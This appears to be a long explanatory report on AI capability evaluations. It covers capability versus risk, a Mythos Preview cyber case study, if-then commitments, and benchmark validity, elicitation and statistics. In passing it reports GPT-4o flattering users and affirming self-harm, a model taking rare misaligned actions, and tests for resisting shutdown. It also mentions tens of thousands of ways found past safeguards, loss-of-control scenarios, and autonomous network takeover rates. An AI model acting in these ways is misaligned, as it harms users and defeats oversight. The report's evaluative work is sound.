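# Evaluating AI capabilities as a common measure across all risk types

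## What capability evaluations are, and how capability differs from risk and harm

A capability evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. The ability tested may be harmless, such as solving equations, or worrying, such as breaking into a computer network. AI companies run these tests before they release a system, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, found that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on these tests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), risk assessments now determine whether developers can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars.

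But the tests measure ability, which is only one factor in how dangerous a system is. A system that could do great damage may be available only to a few trusted users, while a much weaker one may do damage every day because millions of people rely on it carelessly.

### Why developers must test to learn what a model can do

This report concerns general-purpose AI systems, each of which can write prose, draft computer code, answer science questions and operate a computer. Each system is built around a model, a very large program made of layers of simple connected units. Every connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. In the first stage of training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens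 or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further on narrower material, rewarding the outputs they want. Finally, they connect it to other software, such as a chat window, content filters and web access. They often add a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it use tools and work in many steps. The model and this other software together make up the AI system that people use.

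Developers choose the examples and rewards used in training, but they don't program specific abilities, such as finding flaws in web browsers. These abilities form inside the model's weights, and researchers still understand little of what goes on there. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warned that a developer could unintentionally produce a model skilled in deception or weapons design. Ability in one area also doesn't reliably predict ability in another. Bengio and colleagues reported that in late 2025, leading systems answered expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Evaluators therefore have to give the model tasks and see which ones it completes.

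### One model, from capability to harm

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is best known for its ability to find flaws in software. This makes it a useful example for distinguishing capability from risk and harm.

Capability means what a system can do when its operators set it up to do its best, whether or not it would do the same in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's account of its tests, reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of exercise. In one, the model had to break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag"; it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level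 tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other was a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete a chain of 32 steps to gain full control, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole chain in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network, so these figures don't show whether it would attack anything unprompted.

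That is a matter of propensity, meaning what a system tends to do when it has a choice. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, count biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits among a model's propensities. They also note that more of a capability helps with a task, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. For example, a reckless model and one too timid to take any risk will both do badly when a task calls for a sensible bet. Alignment is the tendency to use capabilities in line with human intentions. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, but said that it took misaligned actions on rare occasions and that its skill made these very concerning. Before putting an early version into wide internal use, staff held a 24-hour review of its behaviour to gain assurance that it would not damage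 the company's infrastructure.

A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent a system from causing harm. Examples include training a model to refuse criminal requests, filtering its outputs, and limiting who may use it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied on limiting access. It withheld the model from general release and offered it to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. Most safeguards leave the underlying ability in place, so it matters which version of a model the testers used. Anthropic ran some of its analyses on a version without safeguards, where refusals could not hide what the model was able to do.

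Exposure is the extent of a system's contact with the outside world, including how many people can use it and what it can reach. (In studies of employment, the word instead means the degree to which AI could affect an occupation.) Shevlane and colleagues observed that deployment greatly increases exposure, and with it possible risk. Mythos Preview started with roughly 50 partner organisations. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more. Such an expansion roughly quadruples the number of organisations with access, even if the model itself does not change.

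Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. It depends on capability, propensity, safeguards and exposure, and also on facts about the world that no test of a model includes, such as how well the likely victims defend themselves. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but would not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. A month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version took over one of these networks in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which the April version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. Higher scores on those two networks do little to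 show whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Anthropic's risk judgements changed much less than its test results. The company described a striking leap in benchmark scores over its previous best model but still rated catastrophic risk as low overall. It rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but higher than for previous models". A developer assessing its own product has an interest in a favourable answer, which is a reason to discount the verdict somewhat. But the verdict is consistent with the scores, because a large gain in ability can go with a small change in risk if a lack of that ability was not what had been preventing the harm.

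Harm is damage that has already happened, such as stolen records or a hospital without working computers. The ability to find software flaws can lead to such damage or help to prevent it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the company and its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and that verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the slow part of the work. In 2025, attackers misused an earlier, less capable Anthropic model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites as evidence that the danger is growing. Because the first public accounts of Mythos Preview mostly concern repairs, anyone who used test scores alone to rank the two models by harm done would get the order backwards.

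### Three types of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Malicious use is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. One well-documented case is generating and spreading sexual images of a real person without their consent, which harms the victim psychologically and socially. Malicious use also includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons.

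A malfunction occurs when a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. For example, it may invent a fact or give bad advice that harms a person who acts on it. With AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, people have fewer chances to intervene before a failure does damage. Bengio and colleagues also count loss of control as a malfunction, meaning scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

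With systemic risks there need be no villain and no fault. They arise from the way widespread use of AI changes work, institutions and human habits. By the end of 2025 there were early signs of falling demand for junior workers in some occupations, writing among them, although overall employment showed no effect. A young writer who cannot find a first job has suffered a harm of this type even if every system involved worked exactly as its maker intended. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale risks that come from the most capable models.)

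All three types of risk depend partly on what AI systems can do, but the evidence about them is uneven. Some malicious uses have documented victims. Much of the concern about loss of control still rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theoretical argument.

### The 2023 separation of capability from alignment

Developers were testing language models for gender and racial bias, toxic language, truthfulness and the recitation of copyrighted text well before anyone systematically tested them for catastrophic risks. In 2023, Shevlane and 20 co-authors, including academics and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed extending this testing to risks of extreme scale. Their examples of extreme scale were tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

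Shevlane and colleagues divided the new tests into dangerous capability evaluations, which would measure how capable a model is of causing extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, which would measure its propensity to do so. Here, a dangerous capability means an ability that would remove an obstacle on a credible path to serious harm. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine, including deception, long-horizon planning, acquiring weapons, and cyber-offence. The first skill they listed under cyber-offence was discovering software vulnerabilities. They left out broadly useful skills such as understanding text, although an attacker would need those too. They expected the worst scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities, some of which a user or hired helpers could supply. The alignment evaluations would test, for example, whether a model pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it or resists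 being shut down.

Separating capability from risk and harm supports the rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Evaluators who follow this rule can call for strong controls without first settling who will use the model or how well it behaves. The rule will produce some false alarms, since a model may have a dangerous capability but never be in circumstances where it matters.

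The line between the two kinds of test is not always clear. Shevlane and colleagues treated a model's resistance to malicious users as part of alignment, while a developer who trains a model to refuse such users would call that resistance a safeguard. Their proposal was also narrower than the three risk types. They excluded "structural" risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because they thought testing a model reveals less about such risks. They also excluded failures caused purely by incompetence, because they thought existing tests of accuracy and robustness were better suited to those.

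### Who runs evaluations, and by what methods

Shevlane and colleagues expected evaluations to come from developers, outside researchers given access by developers, and independent auditors, who were scarce at the time. They thought nothing could replace the developer's own testing, because its staff know the model's design and have the deepest access to it. But those staff also work for a company that wants to sell the model, which is the main reason to involve others.

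By 2026 several kinds of organisation were involved in evaluating AI capabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government bodies, to test for cyberattack skills, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. Chat-based questioning was enough then, but the institute has had to build harder exercises since. In China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance maintains the ForesightSafety Bench test suite, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists among its references. University researchers build many of the tests that the other organisations use.

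These groups overlap more than the list suggests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test created by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. Anthropic ran its own models on the test and gave the results and transcripts to the researchers, who verified them. This makes the results more trustworthy than a company's unverified claims, but less so than if outsiders had run the whole test.

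ExploitBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring for comparing models. It uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. A program checks each attempt for 16 separate abilities, from triggering the flaw up to running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos Preview reached that top level on 21 of the 41 flaws.

In an expert red-team exercise, specialists act as adversaries and search for weaknesses or ways to misuse the system, adapting their approach to its responses. This lets them find things a fixed test would miss, but Bengio and colleagues caution that the results can vary with the team's members and instructions. In a trial with human participants, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. Anthropic used all three methods to examine what Mythos Preview could contribute to biological weapons.

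*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) limits the term "capability evaluation" to tests of what systems can and cannot do. It excludes studies of a deployed system's real-world effects, which typically treat the system's help as an intervention on human subjects. A controlled trial with human participants before release falls somewhere between the two, because its result depends on the participants' skill and patience as well as on the model.

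## Why capability is measured whichever risk is feared

The case for measuring capability, whatever danger one has in mind, rests on three premises:

1. An AI system can contribute to a harm only if it can perform some step towards it.
2. The same abilities, such as planning, coding, persuasion and long unsupervised work, serve many different harms, and also serve defence.
3. People who disagree about which risk is worst, or about how fast AI will advance, can still agree on a test result and on what to do if it appears.

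If all three premises hold, one testing programme is useful to people who fear different risks. Each premise is at least partly right, but they don't imply that only highly capable systems are dangerous.

### A system must be able to perform some step

Stated this weakly, the premise is almost a truism, but it lets evaluators argue that a risk is low when a model fails a test. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of tying safeguards to tested abilities, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He considers the risk that a model could serve as the expert adviser that someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons lacks. An ideal experiment would tell determined people with no relevant training to make and release such a weapon, give the model to only some of them, and compare the two groups. Nobody could run that experiment,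 so most evaluators set tasks that are strictly easier than advising on a weapon, such as answering questions about chemistry and biology. If a model does worse on these tasks than a person working without one, it is unlikely to be a useful adviser.

A good score doesn't show that a model could cause harm. A model may know a great deal of textbook biology and still be unable to work out from a photograph why a novice's experiment failed.

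The premise also has to apply to the model combined with any other tools an attacker might use, not only to the model alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that general-purpose systems and specialised biological software may together have capabilities that evaluators would miss if they tested each separately. So a model that can't perform a step itself may still contribute to the harm if it can operate a program that does.

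### The same abilities serve many harms, and defence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that systems able to write working code can also help to create malware, and that systems able to summarise scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. A single ability can contribute to all three types of risk. An agent that can carry out a long project without supervision could take over part of a junior employee's job, run a fraud, or keep working on something its operators would have stopped if they had noticed. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists persuasion, cyberattacks, acquiring money and computing power, and AI research among the abilities that would matter for loss of control, and most of these would also be useful to criminals.

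The ability to do AI research bears on an especially wide range of risks. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, called for new evaluations in early 2025, it put automating AI research first among the abilities it wanted to test. It reasoned that systems able to do the work of top AI researchers could make AI develop faster than society can adapt. It also expected AI to master AI research before biology, chemistry or weapons research, because AI research gives quick feedback, needs little physical work and has plenty of training data. On that view, testing how well AI does AI research also gives early warning of its abilities in other sciences.

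*A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a LessWrong post, takes the idea of shared abilities furthest. It divides what any task requires into knowledge, physical capabilities and cognitive capabilities, and argues that nearly all risks require the cognitive ones. It proposes listing 15 to 50 cognitive capabilities and asking which risks each combination could enable. Starting from capabilities is meant to reduce confirmation bias, because an analyst who starts from a feared outcome tends to find reasons for the fear.

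The post is a sketch with no results, and its author says it took 30 to 60 minutes to write. The number of possible combinations of capabilities is daunting. A list of *n* capabilities has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 32,767 for 15 capabilities and about 1.1 quadrillion for 50. The author foresees this problem and suggests starting with the capabilities and risks that matter most.

Even if the list were short, testing an ability that nearly every harm requires would not show which harms to guard against. If planning is such an ability, a rise in planning scores is a reason to worry slightly more about all of them. Open Philanthropy therefore preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of general precursors. It ranked tests of cyber-offence above tests of coding, and tests of the hardest steps in a cyberattack higher still.

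Defenders use these abilities too, as the repairs made with Mythos Preview showed, so a high score is harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

### People who disagree can share a test result

Forecasts of AI progress differ greatly, sometimes even between two answers from the same group. Open Philanthropy cites a 2023 survey of machine-learning experts whose median forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks by 2048. Their median forecast for the full automation of all occupations, a similar-sounding milestone, was 72 years later. A policy that depended on agreement about such questions would be delayed for a long time.

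An if-then commitment is meant to avoid the wait. It has the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and the developer delays release or further development until they are. In Karnofsky's example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store its weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet these conditions shouldn't even keep the model.

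Karnofsky calls this an appealing compromise. People who think the ability could appear at any moment expect the commitment to produce important safeguards soon, while people who think it is remote expect the commitment to require little beyond the tests.

Suppose someone thinks the ability will appear with probability *p*. Testing costs *t*. If the ability appears, the developer also needs safeguards, which cost *C* and prevent harm valued at *B*. The commitment is worthwhile to that person if *p*(*B* − *C*) is greater than *t*. When testing is cheap and the harm is very large, this is true for a wide range of *p*, so a sceptic and an alarmed observer can both sign. But they must still agree that the safeguards would be worth their cost if the ability appeared, and both must trust the test to detect it.

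Trust in the test is the harder condition to meet. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by one group that thinks AI will probably transform the world within a decade or so and another that expects slower change, like that brought by electricity or the internet. They agreed that independent auditors should regularly evaluate advanced systems, that governments should build the expertise to track AI capabilities, and that AI would probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks. They disagreed about what such scores would mean. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect slower change, think these benchmarks are poor measures of the abilities they are named after, so superhuman scores on software tasks wouldn't show that AI could replace software engineers. The other group also sees a gap between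 scores and practical usefulness but thinks it is smaller, and treats some of the benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own development.

*Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one company's experience of the same problem. Anthropic adopted if-then commitments in 2023, partly in the hope that a model crossing a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. It now judges that this mostly didn't happen. Once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

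Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the revision of its policy, writes in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that his earlier language overstated how well capability evaluations would inform the world about risk. He calls it a mistake to have imagined that a model would cross one clear line early enough for the world to respond. Anthropic also points to governments that now put competitiveness and growth first, and clearer test results might not have led them to act.

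Even so, the commitment led Anthropic to switch on stronger safeguards in May 2025, because its rule required them once the company could no longer show that the risk was low. People can agree in advance on how to treat an ambiguous result, though this seems easier within one company than across an industry.

Shared evidence is also useful to rival countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, whose contributors include Chinese companies and European researchers, calls for joint work on safety evaluations so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable". The 2026 Singapore Consensus suggests that even competitors may benefit from sharing risk thresholds. But the 2025 edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, noted that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be too sensitive to share.

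### Harms that need little ability, or come from a lack of it

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a drug and receives a confident but wrong dose. The harm comes from an ability the system lacks. The case still fits the premise about steps, because the system did perform one when it wrote a sentence convincing enough to act on, but the ability that matters is then writing convincingly rather than knowing medicine. Better medical knowledge would make this harm less likely, which is the reverse of the pattern with weapons. It might not reduce the total harm, because people check a system less as they come to trust it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early evidence of this "automation bias".

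Biased screening of job applicants needs even less skill. A simple program that ranks applications by their resemblance to those of past employees could reject qualified women at a company that used to hire mostly men. The program doesn't need to plan, persuade or write code. The damage depends on how many employers use it and whether anyone reviews the rejections. *We have no Science of safe AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, summarises an expert consensus report that lists bias and discrimination among the malfunctions already occurring.

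Specialised biological tools are a different kind of exception. A program that predicts how a virus will mutate may be unable to hold a conversation, and it would score close to zero on a test of general ability. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience earlier assessed 57 advanced tools, rated 13 of them "Red", meaning high concern, and marked another 15 for case-by-case follow-up. Several of the Red tools could, for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. These tools fit the first premise because they can perform a step towards a serious harm, but they are a counterexample to using general capability as a stand-in for danger.

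Even limited AI capabilities can matter for the largest-scale risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that fairly limited systems can become hard to control when organisations deploy them widely enough or let them make important decisions. People can also do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely any of these paths is.

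Every type of risk calls for information about capability, but not every harm requires high capability. The information needed also varies. For a weapon, an assessor needs to know whether a system can ever perform a difficult step, since one success may be enough. For medical advice, the assessor needs to know how often the system is wrong, and for which patients. To forecast job losses, the assessor needs to know which tasks a system can do reliably and cheaply enough for an employer to hand them over, as well as a good deal about employers. A single score for general ability is not enough to fully answer any of these questions.

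### What current tests can and cannot rule out

The first premise lets evaluators infer low risk from a missing ability, but only if a test can show that the ability is missing. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities helped to write, concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A model that fails a task under the conditions evaluators tried might still complete it under others. The worst behaviour they find is therefore a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the danger.

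In one of the document's examples, from April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how excessively its GPT-4o model agreed with users. The model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. The document also describes a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in public use.

Evaluators can learn more about what a model might do by testing a version without safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, by giving the model tools, or by making small changes to its weights. According to the Consensus, none of these methods yet gives high confidence about the worst case.

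The easy tests that Karnofsky described have also lost much of their value, because they are reassuring only while models fail them. By mid-2026, several developers had reported that their evaluations no longer ruled out a "high" risk of biological misuse. This is a weaker claim than saying the risk had been shown to be high, though people often confuse the two. Researchers had also found that models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology protocols.

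The 2025 edition described the science of evaluating capabilities and propensities as "nascent". The 2026 edition describes it as "not fully mature", which is only a small improvement. Yet it also concludes that AI capabilities are still insufficient for a loss of control. It says no single test could establish this, so the conclusion must rest on experts' interpretation of many partial results.

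### Whether the danger lies in deployment instead

Some researchers think the attention to models is misplaced. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that whether a use is safe depends mostly on context that the model can't see. Their clearest example is a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the attacker need not show to the model. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Similarly, they argue that most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are general questions about biology, and that the hard parts of an attack are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for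 instance in email scanners.

The argument is strong on where to put defences but weaker as a reason not to measure capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't use it as one. They think it is pointless to ask whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes, but they want red teams to find out what attackers can newly do with AI. Defenders would need early warning of a system that could scan social media for a target, write the email, take over the account, steal the data and hide the traces. They also accept that studying the model makes sense for harms such as flawed medical advice. They want third parties to lead the red-teaming, because a developer has little reason to build the best possible hacking system out of its own product and then admit that it can't prevent others from doing the same.

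In a reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe accepts many of their points but rejects the general rule. O'Keefe thinks that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement.

Marginal risk, the measure Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, also depends on capability. It is the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. In 2024 they judged that openly available models added little risk through automated searches for software flaws. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, new models have since raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and many scientists expect such abilities to spread, partly through open models. A new release can therefore make a judgement about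 marginal risk out of date, and checking whether it has requires another capability test.

Other critics look to institutions. Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the abilities of AI systems that have serious consequences, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, limit and interrupt those systems. The gap widens if C_AI grows faster than C_control, though it may still leave an adequate margin of safety, and even a constant gap may already be too large. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand that nobody can calculate. But it shows that a country could become safer by improving its institutions, or less safe by dismantling them, without any change in its AI systems.

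Capability evaluations inform only the first of these terms. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that when a company finds worrying behaviour in a model, much of the resulting risk depends on whether staff escalate it or play it down to protect other priorities. Audits of how organisations handle such findings are still uncommon. The Consensus also asks evaluators to document the system's version, its environment, the methods used to draw out its abilities, and the assumptions that link its test behaviour to a risk.

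## How a test result is produced and what it proves

An evaluation score describes how a model performed under particular conditions. Evaluators choose which ability to test, which tasks represent it, what tools and how much time the model gets, how many attempts it can make, and how to mark the results. Two competent teams can make different choices and get very different scores from the same model, so a score is hard to use without knowing how the team produced it.

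### Naming the ability and choosing the tasks

Testing for a dangerous ability usually starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI system to cause serious harm, or how the system could cause it by itself. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the rest of the process. Evaluators design proxy tasks, safe and testable substitutes for the dangerous ones, and then try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as holding it back until the risk is dealt with.

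If experts think that a lack of laboratory skill is the main thing stopping novices from making a biological weapon, evaluators can test whether a model helps novices carry out laboratory procedures, an example given in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). But if the experts have picked the wrong obstacle, a model that doesn't help with laboratory procedures may still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested.

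Broad abilities such as "reasoning" are harder to measure. GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, was meant partly to test informal reasoning. But a model also has to read each problem correctly and do the arithmetic, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether the reading, the reasoning or the arithmetic was at fault. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. GSM8K has good construct validity as a test of school mathematics but less as a test of general logical reasoning.

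Many benchmarks are published without evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted quite weak evidence, such as the creators' suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better. Most articles (78.2%) defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

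A test can work well even if its makers never explain why, so these figures don't show that the other 46.6% of benchmarks are invalid. The review also left out tests that companies and governments build for themselves, including most tests for dangerous abilities. Where two experts reviewed the same article, they agreed only moderately.

Any test is also only a small sample of the questions its makers could have asked. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, the creators used whatever data was easy to get, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well the model handles large numbers.

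The questions may also have leaked into the model's training data, a problem evaluators call contamination. Models do much worse on newly written problems that resemble GSM8K's, so some of the improvement on the original set probably came from memorization. Contamination is one of the few faults that make a model look more capable than it is.

### Building the scaffold and drawing out the ability

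Next, evaluators build the scaffold that gives the model its tools. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or more attempts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that poor elicitation leads evaluators to underestimate what models can do.

A recent dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, shows how a scaffold can hide an ability. The player has to discover the rules of each game by playing it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The company's GPT-5.6 Sol model therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise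 older material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the benchmark's organisers later found a large difference too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer Astra model scored at best 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features.

ARC Prize now reports both figures because it thinks they measure different things. The standard scaffold gives models from every company the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons fair. The higher score is more useful for judging what Astra can do when a capable user runs it.

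Scaffolds matter more for some models than for others. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. One scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and acting, another had the model write a full plan before starting, and the third split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, while the gap for GPT-5.5 was about 6 points. Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on these questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models.

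The 28-point gap leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of its lower score.

Weak elicitation also affects published research. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, calls this the "publication elicitation gap". It cites work by METR, an organisation that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks. METR found that on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation had a much larger effect than differences between model versions.

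### Running attempts, grading them and comparing with people

A model's output is partly random, so it may fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next. Evaluators therefore run several attempts. If each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The 89% figure matters for an attacker, who can usually see whether a break-in has worked and keep trying until it does, but not for a patient who can't tell which of ten answers about a drug dose is right.

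Grading is easy when a program can check the result, for instance by running the model's code, but written answers are harder to grade. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which can mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it unexpectedly. Another 17.1% used a language model as a judge at least some of the time, and any mistakes the judge makes affect the score. AISI's research programme, described in *Science of Evaluations*, includes a statistical method for checking such judges. The institute also analyses transcripts of agents' attempts, which can show that a model refused the task or ran into a broken tool. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

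A score is easier to interpret next to a human result, but only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the review had one. The comparison depends on who takes the test and on their time, tools and pay. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3 and reports that humans can solve every game. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Both can be true if some players finish each game but the average player leaves some games unfinished or takes extra moves, which the scoring penalises.

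Long tasks make human comparisons expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a test suite with 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

### Stating the uncertainty, and saying what the score means

Evaluators should also report how much chance could have affected the result. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Chance can have a large effect when the sample is small. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

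That interval covers only the luck of the ten attempts. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators also need an explicit theory of capability, meaning a statement of what it is to be capable at the task and how that produces the answers they observe. Most benchmarks report average accuracy, which fits classical test theory, a model that psychologists developed for human tests:

φ = θ + ε

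Here φ is the observed score, θ the true score and ε a random error that averages zero. With enough questions the errors cancel out. Jo and Wilson think this assumption is reasonable for people but often fails for AI, because small changes in wording or settings can push a model's answers consistently in one direction. For question *i*, they write:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

The added terms stand for the effects of the question's wording, the model's settings and the surrounding context. If evaluators ask every question with the same settings, adding questions shrinks ε but does not change r(h). A large test can therefore give a precise result that is wrong for other set-ups. Evaluators can measure these effects by rewording questions and varying the settings.

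Another theory, item response theory, estimates ability from which questions a model gets right. In its common form, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(aθ − b)

where θ is now the model's ability, b reflects the question's difficulty, a is how strongly ability affects the answer, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. In Jo and Wilson's experiments with seven small open models, one model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on one of them, because its questions were easier. The two theories generally ranked the models in the same order, though, so the choice mattered more for the size of the differences than for which model came first.

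Jo and Wilson want evaluators to publish an "Evaluation Card" that states what a higher score means, which skills the tasks require, which conditions the evaluators held fixed, and whether the conclusion still holds under another theory. One objection is that developers need quick, simple scores to guide their daily work, and can tolerate some ambiguity if the scores track what they care about. Jo and Wilson don't object to such scores, but warn that people reuse them for other purposes. This warning is especially relevant to release decisions, where people may treat a benchmark built to track progress as evidence that a model is safe.

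### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model completes a task without having seen the answer, and the grading is sound, then it can do that task under those conditions. The result sets a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure doesn't establish an upper bound, the most the model could do under any conditions, because it may be due to a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools rather than a lack of ability.

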